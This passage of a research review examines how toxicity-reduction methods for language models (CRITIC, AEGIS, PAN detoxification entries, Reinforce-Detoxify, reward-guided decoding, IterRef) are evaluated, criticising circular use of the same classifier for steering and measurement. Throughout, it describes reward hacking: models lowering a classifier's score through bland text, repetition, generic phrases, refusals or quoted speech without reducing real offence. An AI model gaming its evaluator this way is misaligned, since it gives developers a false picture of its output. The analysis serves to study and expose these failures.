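Many continuations never reached the threshold. The expected maximum toxicity was 0.173, and it would have been below 0.10 if all 25 continuations of every prompt had ended below 0.10. In the paper's pseudocode, a loop that runs out of rounds returns its last draft, even if an earlier one was better.

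### The same API steers and measures

Perspective's scores determined which texts the model rewrote, what feedback the critique contained, when the loop stopped and how its success was measured. The results therefore don't reveal errors in the scores. If Perspective gives an abusive text 0.05, the loop doesn't rewrite it and the evaluation counts it as harmless. This error is common with implicit hate speech, since Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. Perspective can also give a harmless text 0.40, in which case the model rewrites it and the evaluation counts the lower score as an improvement.

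The number of texts a classifier flags can fall much further than the number people object to. Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 1,000 texts and people also object to 200, but only 150 texts are on both lists. The loop then cuts the number of flagged texts to 40, an 80% drop. People objected to three quarters of the flagged texts, so if the same share holds for the 160 that are no longer flagged, they objected to 120 of those. If the rewrites fix all 120, the number of texts people object to falls from 200 to 80, a 60% drop. If a third of the 120 are still offensive in words that the classifier misses, the drop is only 40%.

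The results show that a model without special training can use Perspective's feedback to lower Perspective's score, with little harm to perplexity or diversity. They leave open how much less offensive people would find the text, whether another classifier would also score it lower, and whether the rewrites are fair to the groups they mention. Some real improvement is likely, because human ratings in the DeepMind study mostly fell along with Perspective's scores, but the reduction in offence could be much smaller than the 79.2% reduction in the score.

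In CRITIC's maths experiment, the Python interpreter supplied the feedback, but Gou and colleagues judged success by an answer key that the loop didn't use. They could therefore see that on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, CRITIC repaired 117 of 363 wrong programs and broke 41 of the 956 correct ones. The toxicity experiment has no answer key, so nobody knows how many good continuations the loop made worse. The appendix includes manual error analyses for the maths problems and factual questions, but for toxicity it has only plots of the scores by round, three examples and the prompts. The paper reports no human ratings of toxicity and no scores from a second classifier.

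### Did Perspective's feedback contain real information?

The results without Perspective can be read in CRITIC's favor. The model had to imitate Perspective's percentages after seeing five worked examples, and the probability of toxicity rose slightly for both models. Perplexity rose more than it did with the API, which suggests that the models did rewrite their text. If any rewriting lowered Perspective's score, the probability of toxicity would have fallen here too. The API must therefore have supplied something the models lacked, and since Perspective was trained on human ratings, this presumably included information about what offends people.

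This is a good argument, but it doesn't separate the effect of the critique from that of the stopping rule. Rejecting drafts until one passes lowers the score even without a critique, as it did when DeepMind redrew samples. To test the critique, Gou and colleagues would have needed a loop with the same threshold but an uninformative critique. They made a similar comparison for factual questions, where critiques beat fresh attempts by 3.3 to 4.5 percentage points, but not for toxicity. Scoring toxicity with Perspective also favours Perspective's own feedback.

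*On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023) reports that average toxicity fell over repeated self-correction, mostly in the early steps. Self-criticism may therefore not fail in general, and its failure in CRITIC may depend on the prompt or the models.

Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, distinguishes two roles that a language-model judge can have in search. As an evaluator, it scores finished systems for a leaderboard. As a system component, it might rerank the documents that a system has found. Dietz considers the gains from the second use genuine because human assessors have confirmed them. One such judge, UMBRELA, improved the rankings of several entries in a 2024 competition when people assessed the results.

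Once a system contains the judge, the judge's score is no longer a reliable measure of that system, because it partly reflects the system's access to the judge. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a standard formula for ranking by keywords. BM25 would then get a perfect score regardless of how good its results were.

So Perspective may well have been a useful component of CRITIC, but its scores can't establish how useful. Dietz recommends fresh human judgement in every development cycle, because developers can build almost any automatic safeguard, such as an ensemble of judges, into the system too. Her short position paper is about relevance rather than toxicity, but the argument holds for any evaluator that a loop can query.

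### A language model as the evaluator

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, partly separated scoring from feedback. Perspective still scored the answers, but a language model supplied the feedback. They first had four Chinese models adopt various personas and talk about 240 social groups. They then took the 1,000 prompts that had produced the most toxic answers from one of the models, Qwen, and had an evaluator assess each new answer and suggest changes. The evaluator was either Qwen itself or an external model, Baidu's Ernie-Character-8K. They report that feedback from an external evaluator can substantially reduce toxicity.

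A lower Perspective score is better evidence in this design than in CRITIC, because Ernie and Perspective may make different errors. However, the 1,000 cases were also chosen by their Perspective scores. Qwen's answers vary between attempts, so the highest scores come partly from unlucky attempts, and asking again would lower the average. The fair comparison is therefore with a second attempt made without feedback. These models also often refuse such requests, and a refusal gets a low toxicity score whether or not it was the best answer.

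### Training the reviser

Before CRITIC, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, had trained a separate model to do the revising. Their method, Self-Correct, starts with several continuations of each prompt by GPT-2 Large. Perspective's score determines the value v of each continuation, with lower toxicity counting as higher value. Whenever one continuation y′ has a higher value than another, y, the two form a training pair, and a second GPT-2 Large learns to turn y into y′. Training samples the pairs with a probability proportional to

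exp(α · [v(y′) − v(y)] + β · s(y, y′)),

where s is the similarity of the two texts. A larger α favours big improvements in the score, and a larger β favours small edits. CRITIC's toxicity loop has nothing like the second term. Later loops, such as AEGIS, made similarity a threshold of its own.

With up to three corrections, the probability of toxicity on 10,000 non-toxic prompts fell from 0.520 to 0.026, while perplexity rose only from 11.31 to 11.81. When Welleck and colleagues also gave the reviser feedback such as "decrease toxicity in profanity", the probability fell to 0.020. The reviser also worked on text from the much larger GPT-3, although it had trained only on text from GPT-2.

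Without this extra feedback, Self-Correct doesn't need Perspective after training. But Perspective's scores guided the training and also provided the main toxicity results, so the evaluation is as circular as CRITIC's. The risk of reward hacking is probably greater, because a model trained on many scored pairs has more opportunity to learn the classifier's errors than one that reads at most four short critiques of its text.

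### Scores that changed while the text stayed the same

Gou and colleagues also compared CRITIC with Self-Correct and several other trained methods, and concluded that it performed about as well as the best of them. They copied the figures for those methods from Welleck and colleagues, who had taken most of them from an earlier paper, so the comparison mixes scores from different dates.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how much this can matter in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In their test, run in February 2023 while Gou and colleagues were running their own experiments, about 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts lost their toxic label. Many of the largest changes look like corrections of old errors. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, while scores for some sentences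 with unusual compound swear words rose from about 0.1 to almost 0.9.

Scores could also change within months. UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, was published with an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text and got 23.6%, and they found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the difference. The changes affected some methods more than others, so they could alter a ranking. On HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models, rescoring changed 24 positions in the main toxicity ranking and moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd place.

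This makes CRITIC's comparison with the older methods unreliable. If Self-Correct's scores had dropped by the same proportion as UDDIA's, its expected maximum toxicity would be about 0.12 instead of 0.171, well below the 0.173 of ChatGPT with CRITIC. Comparing ChatGPT with and without the loop is safer because all the scores date from the same four months, although an unannounced update could have come between two runs. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all available texts for every new comparison and assuming that the scores of unreleased texts are out of date.

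## AEGIS and multilingual detoxification: one threshold for toxicity, another for meaning

CRITIC stops as soon as the toxicity score is low enough, so a rewrite that has lost the original's meaning can pass. An obvious remedy is to add a second threshold for similarity to the original. *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop with both thresholds on hateful and offensive posts in English, Mandarin Chinese and Korean. A similarity threshold would probably have caught the last draft of the library comment, but it is much less useful against a rewrite that keeps most of the words and changes the claim.

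### Marking, rewriting and checking

AEGIS starts with a detector, a classifier that labels each token as harmless, mildly harmful or strongly harmful and predicts which group the text targets. AEGIS joins neighbouring harmful tokens into spans, then discards single-token spans, which tend to be unreliable, and spans in which the detector's confidence never reaches 0.6. The remaining spans go into a prompt for the generator, an off-the-shelf language model that rewrites the text. Because the prompt identifies the problem words, the generator should be able to leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

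The loop then checks the rewrite against two thresholds, one for toxicity and one for fidelity, which it measures as BERTScore between the rewrite and the original. If either score misses its threshold, the loop prompts the generator to check whether all toxicity is gone and the original meaning is preserved, and to criticise and rewrite its text accordingly. The loop ends when the text meets both thresholds or after three rounds.

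The evaluation is partly circular, as it was in CRITIC. Park and colleagues calculated the final toxicity scores with Perspective and their own detector, which had also guided the rewriting, and BERTScore was both a stopping criterion and a reported result. But they also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in the loop, rate the rewrites from 1 to 5 for preserved meaning and for reduced toxicity.

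### Four scores for the same rewrites

The first three rows of this table compare versions of the pipeline. The last two are older English detoxification models.

| Rewriter | BERTScore (higher is better) | Toxicity score (lower is better) | Gemini: meaning | Gemini: toxicity reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 4.37 |
| With marked spans | 0.90 | 0.35 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
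| With marked spans and reflection | 0.88 | 0.25 | 3.19 | 4.66 |
| ParaDetox | 0.91 | 0.34 | 5.00 | 1.53 |
| DetoxLLM | 0.83 | 0.40 | 3.60 | 4.90 |

Reflection (the rounds of self-criticism) lowered the toxicity score from 0.35 to 0.25. BERTScore fell from 0.90 to 0.88, while Gemini's rating for meaning rose from 3.00 to 3.19. The two measures of meaning moved in opposite directions, and both changes are small. Nearly all of Gemini's averages in the paper are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that it rated only about 30 texts per system. If so, the rise of 0.19 comes from about six extra points in total and may be due to chance.

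Gemini's rating itself is more informative than the change in it. Gemini's instructions define a 3 as "some of the meaning is preserved", so a BERTScore of 0.88 can accompany a substantial loss of meaning. The generator alone still scored 0.82, although Gemini rated the meaning as largely changed. The paper doesn't give the values of the two thresholds, but a fidelity threshold of 0.80 would have accepted the average rewrite from every system in the table.

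Park and colleagues also plotted the scores by round. Further rounds could improve the toxicity scores, especially in Chinese and Korean, but they sometimes reduced semantic similarity. They advise developers to adjust the number of rounds to the task.

The two measures of toxicity disagree even more. Rewrites by the generator alone have a very bad toxicity score of 0.84, yet Gemini gave them 4.37 out of 5 for toxicity reduction. The toxicity score depends on the rewrite alone, whereas Gemini compares the rewrite with the original and judges how many offensive expressions are gone. This may be one reason for the disagreement, since a rewrite without the swear words can still be hostile.

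Another possible reason is that small models often do something other than rewrite. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi et al., 2025), a human annotator sorted 36 failed detoxifications by type of error. Some outputs replied to the insult, some refused the task, and others added a comment or left out part of the sentence. A reply such as "It is wrong to call people vermin" is not abusive, but a toxicity classifier may react to "vermin". Such outputs would explain both the disagreement and the low rating for meaning, though this is only a guess.

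The two evaluators also disagree about purpose-built systems. ParaDetox has a slightly better toxicity score than DetoxLLM, but Gemini rated its toxicity reduction at 1.53 and DetoxLLM's at 4.90. No people rated the texts, so the study can't show which evaluator was right.

Park and colleagues call their study exploratory and don't claim to outperform earlier systems. Their generators had at most 4.3 billion parameters, and a stronger model might not need marked spans.

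### "A burden to society"

In one of the paper's Chinese examples, AEGIS turned "Disabled people are a burden to society" into "Disabled people are a part of society". This replaces contempt with inclusion, and whoever wrote the original would hardly accept it as a paraphrase, even though the two sentences don't strictly contradict each other.

BERTScore is likely to accept it. Both Chinese sentences have ten characters, and seven of these are the same and in the same order. Suppose that the shared characters have a similarity of 0.95 (less than 1 because their vectors depend on context) and that the best matches for the other three have a similarity of 0.60. The score is then

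(7 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.845.

These similarities are invented, but the actual Chinese averages for AEGIS were 0.82 or lower. A threshold that rejects a score of 0.845 would therefore also reject most ordinary rewrites.

Even the characters that differ may lower the similarity score only slightly. Language models learn a word's vector from the contexts in which it appears, and words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts. For instance, people call a relative "a burden to the family" or "a blessing to the family", so the vectors for the two nouns may be fairly close.

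A stricter threshold could make the results worse. The sentence "The state spends a lot of money on supporting people with disabilities" keeps some of the original's economic content without the contempt. But it shares fewer words with the original than the reversed sentence does, so it would probably get a lower BERTScore.

Whether the reversal is a failure depends on what the text is for. A platform that publishes the new sentence under the author's name attributes to him a view he doesn't hold and hides his prejudice from readers and moderators. But when a developer is cleaning up a chatbot's output, there is no author to misrepresent, and almost everyone would prefer the new sentence. Park and colleagues present the example as intended behaviour, but warn that it isn't evidence that AEGIS consistently preserves ideological content.

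This sentence is offensive because of what it claims, so no rewrite can remove the offence and fully preserve the claim. A loop meant to be faithful would have to mark the text as impossible to rewrite, and AEGIS has no such option.

People who rewrite toxic texts for research do have this option. PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, held detoxification tasks in 2024 and 2025, for which annotators wrote polite reference versions of toxic sentences. The 2024 task covered vulgar and profane language but excluded hateful insults against people or groups (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*). Annotators could also skip a text that they couldn't make polite.

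*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a native speaker went through 3,488 Japanese sentences to obtain 600 usable pairs, mostly because the other sentences were toxic throughout. For French, a language model screened the candidates and rejected about half of the highly toxic sentences but only 22% of the moderately toxic ones. More toxic texts are less likely to have a version that is both faithful and polite. AEGIS used collections of hate speech, where this problem is worst.

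### The joint metric

Instead of setting separate thresholds, PAN combines its measures into one score. In 2024 the joint metric was

J = average of (style × similarity × fluency),

where each factor lies between 0 and 1. Style is the probability, according to a toxicity classifier, that the rewrite is non-toxic. For similarity, a model called LaBSE turns the original and the rewrite into one vector each, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. The fluency score was ChrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters the rewrite shares with a human reference.

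Multiplying the factors penalises a text that fails completely in one respect. If a loop replaces every insult with "Please be kind", the output might score 1.0 for style, 1.0 for fluency and 0.2 for similarity. The average is 0.73, but the product is only 0.2. Multiplying still allows smaller trade-offs. With equal fluency, a rewrite that scores 0.95 for style and 0.70 for similarity (product 0.67) beats one that scores 0.80 for both (0.64), even if readers would have found the second polite enough.

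ChrF was the weakest of the three measures. Even a fluent rewrite gets a low score if it uses different words from the reference. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared ChrF with human fluency ratings for the 2024 systems and found almost no correlation in five of the nine languages, including English. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) calls ChrF a "coarse approximation" of fluency.

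The organisers therefore revised the metric for 2025, and all three measures now use the original, the rewrite and the human reference. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which describes one of the entries, reports that similarity to the original has a weight of 0.4 and similarity to the reference 0.6. XCOMET, a model built to evaluate translations, scores fluency. The style score is 0 if the rewrite is more toxic than the original and 1 if it is less toxic than the reference. Once a rewrite is less toxic than the reference, reducing its toxicity further does not raise the style score, which removes one incentive to sanitise.

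The revised metric gives surprisingly high scores to systems that do nothing. Averaged over the nine languages with training data, a baseline that copied every toxic text unchanged scored 0.475, up from 0.126 under the 2024 metric. Human references scored 0.854. A score of 0.6 is therefore weaker than it may look, since it is only about a third of the way from the baseline to the human references.

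### A second pass whenever the classifier objects

*ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to the 2025 task with a short refinement loop. The system uses a dictionary to find and mark toxic words, then a language model rewrites the text and a classifier checks the result. If the classifier estimates the probability of toxicity at more than 0.5, the model rewrites the text again. The loop has no threshold for similarity.

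In English, the style score rose from 0.899 for the team's previous version to 0.922 for this one, while similarity to the original fell from 0.676 to 0.604. The new version's rewriter had also had more training, so the second pass may explain only part of the change. But Lai-Lopez and colleagues found that when the classifier sent texts back, the second pass sometimes produced generic phrases such as "Please be kind", regardless of the input. They also report outputs that repeated part of the prompt.

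The system also made errors unrelated to excessive caution. It reduced "You're a bitch and you know it" to "You know it", which is polite and nearly meaningless. It changed a sentence calling New Zealanders an obscene name to "New Zealanders need to get a mention". In Chinese, PAN's classifier rated only 28.1% of the final rewrites non-toxic, even though the team's own classifier had checked every first draft. Either the team's classifier missed much of what PAN's classifier flagged, or the second pass failed to fix it.

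The apparent large improvement over backtranslation in the team's results table comes at least partly from a change in the fluency metric. Backtranslation, a baseline that translates a text into English, detoxifies it there and translates it back, has a joint score of 0.495 using ChrF. The final system has 0.612 using XCOMET, which gives higher scores. When the organisers applied the same metric to both in English, backtranslation scored 0.684 and the team's system 0.667.

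The system also scored below the model its rewriter was further trained from, mT0-XL-Detox-ORPO, a leading system from 2024 that the organisers used as a baseline. Across the nine languages with training data, the original model scored 0.675 and the team's system 0.612. In the six languages without training data, the team's system scored 0.471, slightly less than copying the toxic text (0.482). Together, the dictionary, the additional training and the second pass lowered the official score, although the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

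### How the automatic rankings compared with human judgement

In 2024, the organisers based the final ranking on crowdworkers' assessments of 100 rewrites per language from each system. The crowdworkers judged whether the original or the rewrite was more offensive, said whether the two had the same meaning, and rated how fluent each text was. The organisers then multiplied the resulting scores, as in the automatic metric.

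For the 15 teams with human scores in all nine languages, the average automatic and human scores have a rank correlation of about 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But for the 17 teams with human scores in English, the English correlation is only about 0.07. Some of the English results are below, with ranks among the 17 teams in brackets.

| Team | Automatic score | Human score |
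|---|---|---|
| SmurfCat | 0.602 (1st) | 0.832 (8th) |
| nikita.sushko | 0.553 (2nd) | 0.702 (14th) |
| SomethingAwful | 0.522 (5th) | 0.864 (5th) |
| mkrisnai | 0.475 (10th) | 0.890 (2nd) |
| cake | 0.408 (15th) | 0.907 (1st) |

The averages probably agree so well because some systems failed badly in particular languages and got low scores in both human and automatic evaluation. One team, for example, scored about 0.06 in Amharic on both. In English, most systems wrote competent sentences, so the automatic ranking depended more on whether they happened to use the same words as the reference.

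Optimising for the metric may also have contributed. The automatic leaderboard was public during the competition, and Dementieva and colleagues note that some teams tuned their models for it. The SmurfCat team, whose model the ylmmcl team later used, generated several candidates and used style and similarity scores to help choose one. Much of SmurfCat's advantage was real, since it had the best automatic average and also came second in the human ranking.

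In Hindi, however, the automatic metric wrongly ranked SmurfCat above the human references. It gave SmurfCat 0.355 and the references 0.298, whereas crowdworkers gave SmurfCat 0.683 and the references 0.965.

There was no human ranking in 2025. For a second leaderboard, the organisers trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge toxicity and similarity, mostly on human ratings from earlier competitions. They found no suitable judge for fluency, because every model they tested had a correlation below 0.35 with human ratings. For the 14 teams listed, the two leaderboards have a rank correlation of about 0.8 across the languages with training data and 0.7 in English. The English rankings agree much better than in 2024, but both are now automatic.

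The official metric and the judge still ranked machines differently against people. On the official metric, no team beat the human references in any language, but the judge scored several systems above the references in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew. In English, OpenAI's o3-mini, which the organisers included as a baseline, scored 0.688 on the official metric, against 0.822 for the references. The judge gave it 0.893 and the references 0.846. The official metric is biased towards the references because more than half of the similarity score rewards resemblance to them, so even a better rewrite loses points for being different.

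## Toxicity classifiers as the reward in training and guided generation

CRITIC and AEGIS revise one text at a time without changing the language model. Developers can also use a classifier's score as a reward, either to train the model or to steer it while it writes. The score then affects everything the model produces, and the output usually has no original text whose meaning it should preserve. So while a rewriting loop may drop a comment's only fact, an over-optimised model is more likely to repeat itself, write bland text or refuse harmless requests.

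### From a probability to a reward

The reward r(x) for a text x is usually the classifier's probability that x is non-toxic. If developers maximised only this reward, the model would end up producing the few texts with the highest scores. They therefore subtract a penalty on KL divergence and maximise

average of r(x) − α · KL(p, p₀),

where p₀ is the original model's distribution of texts, p is the new one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement*, start from the known solution to this problem:

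p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/α).

The ideal model multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With α = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, a text that scores 0.95 becomes 2.7 times more likely relative to one that scores 0.85, although few readers would find either rude. The formula amplifies bias in the same way. If the classifier had the average bias of 0.24 against the word "gay" that Hartmann and colleagues measured, a harmless sentence about gay people would become 11 times less likely relative to the same sentence about the majority group.

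Several methods can approximate p*. Policy-gradient training changes the model's weights. The model writes a text, the classifier scores it, and the algorithm makes the chosen words more probable if the score exceeds a baseline and less probable otherwise. Reward-guided decoding leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of each next word. Iterative resampling repeatedly replaces parts of a text and uses the reward to decide whether to keep the changes.

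Training has the widest effects because a trained model retains whatever raised the score and applies it to other prompts, whereas a refinement loop that finds a draft that exploits a flaw in the classifier starts afresh on the next run. Training also has no natural point at which a text is civil enough. *Text Detoxification* (2025), for example, describes a rewriter trained on a reward that combines a classifier's score with similarity to the original. Its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, compares several rewrites of the same sentence by subtracting their mean reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

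Suppose four rewrites have rewards of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns these into −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, the same values that rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 would give. The training signal is therefore just as strong when all four rewrites are fine, though much of it may then be noise in the evaluator. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the damage.

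### Reinforce-Detoxify

The two 2021 studies had found that detoxification made models worse at handling text by and about minorities. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) tried to solve this problem in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. They trained a reward model on 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had published in 2019. Human raters had labelled all the comments for toxicity and about 405,000 of them for the groups mentioned. A single network learned to predict toxicity, its subtypes, and mentions of gender, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Learning to recognise a group separately from toxicity should make the network less likely to confuse the two.

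The additional tasks made the classifier more accurate. Precision, the share of its flags that were correct, rose from 0.83 to 0.89, and recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, rose from 0.71 to 0.90. But these figures cover all comments together, so they don't show whether the classifier raised fewer false alarms about minorities.

Faal and colleagues then used its toxicity output to train the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, on at least 150,000 continuations. The algorithm strengthened the KL penalty when the divergence exceeded a target of 18 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and weakened it when the divergence was lower. This target leaves a lot of room for change, because 18 nats over a 20-token continuation means that the trained model gives each token it writes a probability about 2.5 times as high, on average, as the original model would.

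On toxic prompts, the probability of toxicity according to Perspective fell from 0.70 to 0.04, and on non-toxic prompts from 0.23 to 0.005. The best rival method, continued training on non-toxic text, lowered it only to 0.45 on toxic prompts. But another, PPLM, raised it to 0.34 on non-toxic prompts, so the rival methods may not have been set up well. Perspective is also only a partly independent evaluator, because Jigsaw, which makes it, also supplied the labels for the reward model.

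To test the effect on different groups, Faal and colleagues used BOLD, a collection of sentence openings about people and beliefs.

| Subject of the prompt | Probability of toxicity, before | After | Perplexity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.52 | 0.022 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 0.43 | 0.020 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 0.37 | 0.018 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 0.45 | 0.018 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
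| Asian Americans | 0.37 | 0.034 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.43 | 0.020 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 0.45 | 0.020 | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell by more than 90% for every group. It had been equally common after prompts about Asian and European Americans, and training left it almost twice as common for Asian Americans, though at a very low level. Perplexity stayed about the same or improved for the four ethnic groups but rose by a third for religion. (The original model's perplexity for religion is identical to its perplexity for women, 71.18, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

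These results don't show that the model still covers marginalised groups as well as before. The 2021 studies measured how well detoxified models predicted text that people had written. Faal and colleagues measured the perplexity of the model's own continuations, which can be low because the text is bland. After "Two Asian girls are talking about", the trained model wrote about a film, its studio and the key players in the project. This is much better than the original continuation, which was about sex, drugs and violence. But three of the five printed examples shift into business language, and Faal and colleagues didn't measure whether the model still wrote about the people in the prompt.

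Faal and colleagues didn't test whether the special reward model helped. They compared it with an ordinary toxicity classifier, but they didn't train a second GPT-2 against the ordinary classifier and compare the two language models.

They also trained a version without the KL penalty, and its text collapsed. One continuation of the prompt about the Asian girls begins with a remark by the government and then repeats the fragment "cour" until it ends. Another repeats "with the relationship". The paper prints only five of these texts and gives no scores for them, but a toxicity reward would probably permit them because the repetition isn't rude, and training a classifier on real comments doesn't teach it to reject gibberish.

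Text can also get worse when developers optimise for higher toxicity. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026), which trains models to write toxic text as test data, limits the reward so that the text stays coherent.

### Steering each word and measuring with two classifiers

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, studied reward-guided decoding. At each step, the language model gives every candidate token v a score z(v), from which it calculates the token's probability. A smaller reward model estimates how acceptable the finished text will be if v comes next, and the system adds this estimate r(v) to the score:

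new score = z(v) + β · r(v).

This multiplies the token's probability by exp(β · r(v)) before the system rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β has the same role as 1/α above. At β = 100, a difference of 0.01 between two tokens' estimates changes their relative probability by a factor of 2.7, and at β = 300 by a factor of 20.

An earlier version of the method ran the reward model separately for each candidate token. Troshin and colleagues replaced that model with a simpler one that scores all candidates in one pass. They trained it on 2 million Jigsaw comments and used it to steer GPT-2 Large on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. They measured toxicity with Perspective and, because its scores change over time, also with an openly available classifier based on the language model RoBERTa.

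The table shows results for the version trained directly on the human ratings when it chooses among 20 candidate tokens. MAUVE measures how closely the steered texts as a whole resemble the unsteered model's, and its best value is 1.

| β | Probability of toxicity (Perspective) | Probability of toxicity (RoBERTa) | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.238 | 11.7 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.112 | 12.3 | 0.96 |
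| 100 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 14.8 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 25.3 | 0.82 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 0.029 | 45.8 | 0.65 |

Stronger steering also reduced toxicity by the second classifier's scores. That classifier, RoBERTa, ranked the methods in much the same way as Perspective but detected more remaining toxicity. Between the weakest and the strongest steering, the probability of toxicity fell by 98% according to Perspective and by 88% according to RoBERTa. At β = 100, RoBERTa flagged at least one continuation for about 16 times as many prompts as Perspective.

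This gap is weak evidence of reward hacking. At β = 300, RoBERTa's average maximum toxicity was 0.050, lower than Perspective's 0.102, so which classifier is stricter depends on the measure. RoBERTa may give more scores near 0 or 1, so that more of them cross the cut-off of 0.5. Evaluators can also give different results when the text was not optimised against either of them. *DSCD* (2025), which describes a detoxification method without a classifier reward, reports an improvement of 4.85% when RoBERTa is the classifier and 1.82% when GPT-4o is.

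The loss of quality is clearer. Up to β = 50, steering removed most of the toxicity while barely worsening perplexity or MAUVE. Raising β from 200 to 300 hardly lowered toxicity on either classifier but nearly doubled perplexity. The share of distinct two-word sequences also fell, from 0.81 at β = 10 to 0.72 at β = 300. A model trained to imitate the older, slower reward model lost fluency more gradually, with a perplexity of 24.5 at β = 300. Variety can also fall without a classifier reward. *UniDetox* (2025), which detoxifies models by training them on specially generated text, found that its strongest setting reduced diversity.

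Text with a low toxicity score can still be menacing in context. In one example, the prompt describes text messages that a woman received from her attacker, one of which begins "If I". With weak steering, the most toxic of the 25 continuations was a threat to kill, which scored 0.86. With the strongest steering, the attacker writes that if he could ever meet anyone in real life, it would be her. This scored 0.24. The sentence would be friendly in most contexts, but many readers would find it menacing from an attacker.

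### IterRef and the turn to quoted speech

The method that Lee and colleagues developed, IterRef, is closer to an ordinary refinement loop. It works with diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. These models normally can't change a word once they have filled it in. IterRef blanks out some of the words again, has the model fill them in, and compares the new reward r′ with the old reward r. It accepts the change with probability

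min(1, exp((r′ − r)/α)).

The procedure always accepts a change that raises the reward. With α = 0.1, it accepts 37% of changes that lower the reward by 0.1 and less than 1% of those that lower it by 0.5. Because the text is still incomplete, the classifier scores the model's current prediction of the finished version.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the procedure produces texts in the proportions given by p* if it is repeated enough times. Because the proof is about the classifier's reward, the procedure converges to a distribution that favours texts in the classifier's blind spot, if it has one.

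In tests that rewarded a small model for positive sentiment, grammatical sentences or fluency, IterRef achieved higher rewards with twice the basic amount of computation than best-of-N and the other methods did with 32 times the basic amount. A few rounds of revision can therefore exert more optimisation pressure than choosing from many finished drafts.

To test detoxification, Lee and colleagues took the 15 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that a classifier rated most toxic and had LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, continue each one 20 times. With at least four times the basic computation, fewer than 10% of the 300 texts counted as toxic. Because there were only 15 prompts, one that always led to toxic text would add 6.7 percentage points to that rate. The reward came from a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, and Lee and colleagues name no other classifier for measuring the result,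 so the evaluation was probably circular. For fluency, by contrast, they used one model to guide the text and a larger one to evaluate it.

The model also tended to reduce toxicity by completing sentences as if they were quoted speech. For example, given the prompt "You people are nothing but", it could write "trouble," and add that a man shouted this before guards led him away, instead of continuing the abuse.

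There is a good case for calling this legitimate. The hostile words are already in the prompt, so the model can't remove them, and a novelist or reporter might continue in the same way. The finished text reports abuse instead of directing it at the reader. Human annotators make this distinction, and quoted abuse accounts for some of the largest disagreements between people and Perspective in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*.

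Quotation would be an exploit if quotation marks and "he said" lowered the classifier's score more than they lowered readers' objections. The model could then lower its toxicity score by attributing equally abusive words to an invented speaker. Researchers could test this by presenting the same abusive words with and without the quotation and comparing how much the classifier's scores and human ratings change. Lee and colleagues don't report such a test, or how often the pattern occurred, so the question is open. Quotation at least leaves the text meaningful, unlike the repetition in Reinforce-Detoxify.

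The same move would be a clear failure in a loop that rewrites someone's comment. If the resident's "you idiot" became something that "someone said", the comment would still contain the insult and would misstate who made it.

### Refusals and independent evaluators

None of these three experiments included human ratings of toxicity, and only Troshin and colleagues evaluated toxicity with more than one classifier. The evidence that a toxicity reward produces repetitive or evasive text is therefore mostly printed examples and automatic measures of fluency and diversity. It shows that these failures occur, but not how often readers would notice them.

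Some newer work separates the training signal from the evaluator. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had models detect and rewrite their own toxic sentences, then trained them to prefer the rewrites. Perspective scored the results but was not used in training. On prompts from ToxiGen, the share of toxic outputs fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. These reductions are more convincing than they would be if Perspective had also supplied the training signal. Perplexity more than doubled for both models, although it remained below 5.

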